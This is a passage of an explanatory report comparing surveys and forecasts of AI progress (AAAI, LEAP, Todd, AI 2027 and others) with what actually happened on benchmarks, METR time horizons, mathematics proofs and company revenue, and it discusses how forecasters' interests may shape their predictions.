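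This compares Anthropic's staff with the public, not with academic researchers, and the two groups do different jobs. Staff may expect more because they have seen unreleased models, or they may have joined because they already expected rapid progress. Either way, ESPAI's dates would probably be earlier if more people from the frontier companies took part.

### Surveys about scaling

The best-known survey result on how developers might reach AGI, rather than when, comes from a 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society. The AAAI invited its whole community to answer questions for the report, and 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to reach AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

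The AAAI survey had 475 respondents. About two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. About 20 per cent were students, and just over half were in North America. The AAAI doesn't report the response rate, so we can't compare it with ESPAI's.

The 76 per cent may also represent far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's 17 themes to answer questions on. Only 55 per cent chose reasoning, and 31 per cent chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in the physical world. If a similar share chose the questions about AGI, about 150 to 260 people answered them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reports the result as 76 per cent of all 475.

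Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* changes the meaning more seriously by saying that the question was about scaling up large language models. The survey's phrase, "current AI approaches", is broader and could include game-playing systems, robot learning and the reasoning models that were then only months old. Doubting that all of these together would be enough is a more sceptical position than doubting that language models alone would be. But the phrase is vague, and respondents may have disagreed about whether it covered reinforcement learning for reasoning.

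The result concerns only whether scaling is enough to reach general intelligence. It doesn't show how much past progress came from compute, or when general intelligence might arrive. Ng, for example, could have answered "very unlikely" in 2017 and still credited larger computers with much of the progress up to then.

Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system that reasons as well as people do. That is close to Marcus's case for hybrid systems. But people who choose to answer questions about reasoning may be unusually interested in symbolic methods, which have long been central to that field. The AAAI gives a similar warning about those who answered its questions on embodied AI.

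From 1 to 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews also surveyed 103 researchers online about whether current methods were enough to reach AGI. All of them had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, says that 52.4 per cent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 per cent thought they might be.

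This result isn't really comparable with that of the AAAI's survey, though it looks like a shift towards confidence in present methods. Cybernews offered an intermediate answer, "might be enough", and its question didn't mention scaling. The 103 people surveyed were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Respondents to the Cybernews survey expected AGI much sooner than ESPAI's did. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. By this definition, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years. Together, about 68 of the 103 respondents said AGI already existed or would within five years. About 54 said AGI needed a breakthrough,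 so at least 19 must have held both views, and doubts about present methods did not always lead to a late forecast.

Some answers are also hard to reconcile. About 23 people said AGI already existed, but only about 20 said current methods were enough to build it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, introduced a standing panel (LEAP) of computer scientists, economists, people who work in technology and other experts. The panelists receive a new set of questions about AI every month and explain their forecasts in writing (Murphy et al., *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

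AI Impacts draws a new sample of respondents for each ESPAI survey from that period's publications, so a change in the forecast date may partly reflect a change in who responded. When a standing panel changes its forecast, more of the change is likely to come from people changing their minds, and their written explanations can show why.

Many of LEAP's questions are about specific, measurable events. In spring 2026 it asked when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an even chance of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The same survey asked how long a task models would manage by the end of 2026, and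 the medians were all between 3 and 4 hours. Researchers can check the panel's accuracy on questions with near deadlines within months, but nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI by 2042.

LEAP also asks about broad scenarios. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A "slow" scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but falls short of transforming society, got 28 per cent. These forecasts are harder to interpret because the descriptions combine several achievements that could arrive years apart. If AI outcompeted every software engineer but could not write a prize-worthy novel, it would be unclear which scenario had happened.

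The essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that wording matters a great deal when results are presented this way. It cites an earlier survey by the same institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5 per cent, or 1 in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were shown examples of other unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Questions about AI progress may not be that sensitive, but wording affects them too, as the difference between ESPAI's dates for tasks and jobs shows.

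Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of the main AI companies do. Portfolio reports that the public expected even less, with lower forecasts than the experts' on 71 per cent of questions. This suggests that Amodei and Hassabis are not typical of AI experts, although the experts disagreed widely. In 2025 LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them put the chance at 81 per cent or more and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. OpenAI's system solved one of the problems in September 2026.

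## How the forecasts compare with what happened

AI's benchmark scores, mathematical ability and revenue have grown faster than most forecasts made since 2022, but forecasts that AI would soon take over whole jobs were more often too early.

### What we can score

To score a forecast, we need a date and an outcome that both sides would recognise. We can't yet score Ng's statement that AGI is decades away. People may also dispute whether AGI has arrived. When OpenAI's president suggested in September 2026 that it might have, the ARC Prize Foundation disagreed. But anyone can look up whether a model reached a certain benchmark score by the end of a year.

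LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, avoids the dispute by asking when most of its own members will agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The institute reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

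Forecasts given as probabilities need a different kind of score, because an event can happen without refuting a forecast that gave it a 7 per cent chance. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and averages the result over many questions. Lower scores are better. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI did reach that standard, so the superforecasters score 0.95 on that question and the experts 0.84. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

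### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice and is concerned about AI risk. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. Annualised revenue is the revenue a company would receive in a year at its current rate.

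| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon, 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
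| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may have been too optimistic. He was right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. If models improve steadily on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a score can seem stuck near zero shortly before it rises sharply.

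The FrontierMath comparison is not quite fair because the test changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says its June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems. A model gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, so the corrections may account for part of the rise to 94 per cent. But the 40 per cent score, which beat Todd's forecast a year early, came before the update. OpenAI, whose models take the test, also paid for its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

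The programming result is based on very few problems. In late 2025 LEAP's median expert predicted a score of 14 per cent on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent by solving 5 of 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved 3 of the 15. Todd's figure for about the same date is 53 per cent. The problem set changes over time, which may explain the difference, but both results are far above the forecast for 2026.

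The rows of the table are not independent tests either. Training models to reason at length improved their performance in mathematics, programming and agentic tasks together, and customers then paid for the better models. A forecaster who underestimated that one development would have underestimated progress in nearly every row.

### METR's time horizon

To measure a time horizon, METR records or estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 80 per cent time horizon is the length at which that chance is 80 per cent. A model with a three-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person three hours.

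Forecasts of the longest horizon depend heavily on which trend people extend. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert on the panel expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's original estimate of the trend. But models had been improving faster since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Doubling every four months would give about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of 6.

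On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours but fell just short of the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5.

The experts' longer forecast looks even more cautious. If the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would still reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The median expert said 2030, so many must have expected progress to slow.

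The measure is less useful for predicting when AI will replace programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what time horizon a system would need to do this, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the necessary horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the predicted date about six months earlier.

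### Who came closest

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what a company leader expected in 6 months took 6 to 18 months.

An older tournament supports part of this order. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate technology and other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential* looks at four AI results, including the Olympiad gold medal. On average, experts had given these results a 24.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

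But over all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts were further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example. They expected $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

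LEAP's results suggest that Todd's order fits the older forecasts better than the newest ones. In late 2025, LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected both AGI and eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts did.

Some forecasters did well in 2025, too. Around the start of that year, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, answered a survey by the AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the group's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. The median forecasts were also almost exactly right about a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. They were 7 points too high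 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, about 13 points too low on simple computer use, and 20 points too low on cybersecurity.

This group's biggest error was underestimating revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one would still have given only about $19 billion.

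### Mathematics

Forecasters made their clearest mistake in mathematics. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054, Todd reports. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, in an 88-hour effort with thousands of agents working in parallel, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

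In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he released the proof as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library certified it as correct a day later. They used several independent checkers and confirmed that the code states the right theorem, because a checker would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

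LEAP's experts came closer than the researchers in the 2024 survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

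How we score these results depends on how the question defines a solution. An OpenAI system produced the Navier–Stokes proof. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the Riemann hypothesis project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Both proofs satisfy LEAP's wording. But a question that required the Clay Mathematics Institute to award its prize for the Riemann hypothesis would still be open, because the institute wrote its rules before such AI existed and has not decided what to do.

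Todd explains that he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Many forecasters probably also judged the problems' difficulty by how long people had failed to solve them. Like Ng's one-second rule, that measure is a poor guide when a program can check every attempt and thousands of agents can try at once.

### Forecasts that were too fast

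In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with the results and found that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that pace, a development the scenario put a year away would take about 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026, when they had more data, and a fuller review in August gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

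Results for individual measures varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. In 2025 revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, and later it grew much faster. The largest AI company in the scenario had revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual revenue was about $65 billion a year.

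One of the grades depends on a mistake in a chart. METR's time horizon grew at 66 per cent of the speed shown in a chart that accompanied the scenario, but that chart did not match the forecasters' own model. Compared with a central run of the model, the horizon grew at 104 per cent of the predicted speed.

By November 2026 the group thought events had moved faster than the scenario in one important respect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, a level that the AI 2027 scenario places five months later. In August even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4 per cent. The forecasters had therefore overestimated progress on several benchmarks but, if METR's estimate is right, underestimated AI's contribution to research.

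They have also changed their dates often. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human programmers moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 in April, and then to November 2027 in August. It is sensible to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives, but we have to score each dated version separately, because the last forecast of anyone who revises often enough will be nearly right.

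Company leaders made three of the four predictions that AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had marked as missed by August 2026. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code in 2025, Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site had settled 5 of its 12 predictions by then. Because it chooses the "loudest" predictions, those it grades probably have a worse record than forecasts in general.

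Amodei's forecast came true at his own company soon afterwards. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the head of Claude Code said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. That delay fits Todd's rule of thumb, although a single AI company isn't typical. The same month, Amodei said that AI was 6 to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. The end of that range is January 2027, and companies are still hiring engineers.

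The fourth miss is Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists. Their number in the United States rose 17 per cent, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's work, and a hospital can use accurate software without dismissing anyone.

### Benchmarks and work inside companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with work inside OpenAI and Google. His comparison raises a similar doubt about all the benchmark forecasts. He calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools the models use.

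Time horizons estimated from the models' general benchmark scores are roughly six hours for Google, 41 times Google's figure, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times OpenAI's figure. The forecast in the original AI 2027 scenario is more than 100 times too high.

Part of this gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and someone who already knows the field might be up to ten times faster. Even if the benchmark times are divided by ten, company tasks are still three or four times shorter than the benchmarks imply.

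If horizons at work doubled every four months, even a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months, but the gap at OpenAI has been widening.

Naam credits AI 2027 with warning that there could be a large gap. By August 2026 its team was also using revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers as measures. Measures taken from real work are also disputed. Kokotajlo thought AI made programmers about twice as fast, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of four times. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

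The best evidence on the other side is that AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected. Epoch AI cites Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict, which implies that revenue should have disappointed the optimists. The revenue growth and Naam's data may both be right, because a model that reliably does 16-minute tasks can be worth a lot to a company with millions of such tasks.

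### Did trusting scale lead to better forecasts?

People who expected trends to continue did fairly well. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that extended each trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* used a similar method in late 2025 to project that language models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. An analysis in July 2026 found that the models had already done so. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

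This doesn't show that compute drives progress, because a person can extend a trend without knowing what causes it. In the tournament, a rule that assumed no change also beat individual forecasters, since many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly.

Forecasters' beliefs about AGI didn't predict their accuracy either. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to how much danger they saw from AI by 2100.

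Forecasters' records also depend on which questions they are judged on, so Marcus and Todd can both have good records over the same period. Marcus scored his own 2025 predictions highly, and several of them were about what AI would not do that year. Todd mostly counts benchmarks and revenue, which rose quickly.

The scored forecasts also don't distinguish the effect of more compute from that of better methods. Todd expected four things to keep improving AI through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software around the models. So far they have, but their combined effect doesn't show how much each contributed. The best score on FrontierMath had jumped from 2 to 24 per cent with o3, whose ability came largely from a new kind of training as well as from more compute. Someone who expected that jump because of larger pretraining runs would have predicted the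 pace correctly for the wrong reason.

AI 2027 provides a more direct test. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated, with great uncertainty, that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. Capabilities had still advanced at about two thirds of the speed the scenario predicted. This counts against the idea that progress depends on ever larger single runs, but companies' total compute had grown roughly as predicted.

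### Forecasters with something to gain

Leaders of AI companies benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq the same week Alpöge released his proof. But company leaders also see models before anyone else, so we can't dismiss their forecasts as advertising. According to Todd, their forecasts have been more accurate than those of most independent forecasters.

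Several critics of scaling also have a financial interest in the debate. LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton have each founded a company that can attract money and staff more easily if people believe the largest laboratories are missing something. They held versions of these views before founding the companies, so the views may have led to the companies rather than the other way round.

Forecasters outside the companies can have a stake too. The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to slow AI development, and forecasts of early dates make its case more urgent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR depends on Anthropic for access to the company's models and staff, so some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on the company.

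Scoring dated forecasts limits the effect of these interests, but companies still control much of the evidence. Naam could compare benchmarks with real work because OpenAI and Google had published their internal results. Anthropic has published less, and it redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. The AI Futures Project relied most on that report when it moved its dates forward in November.
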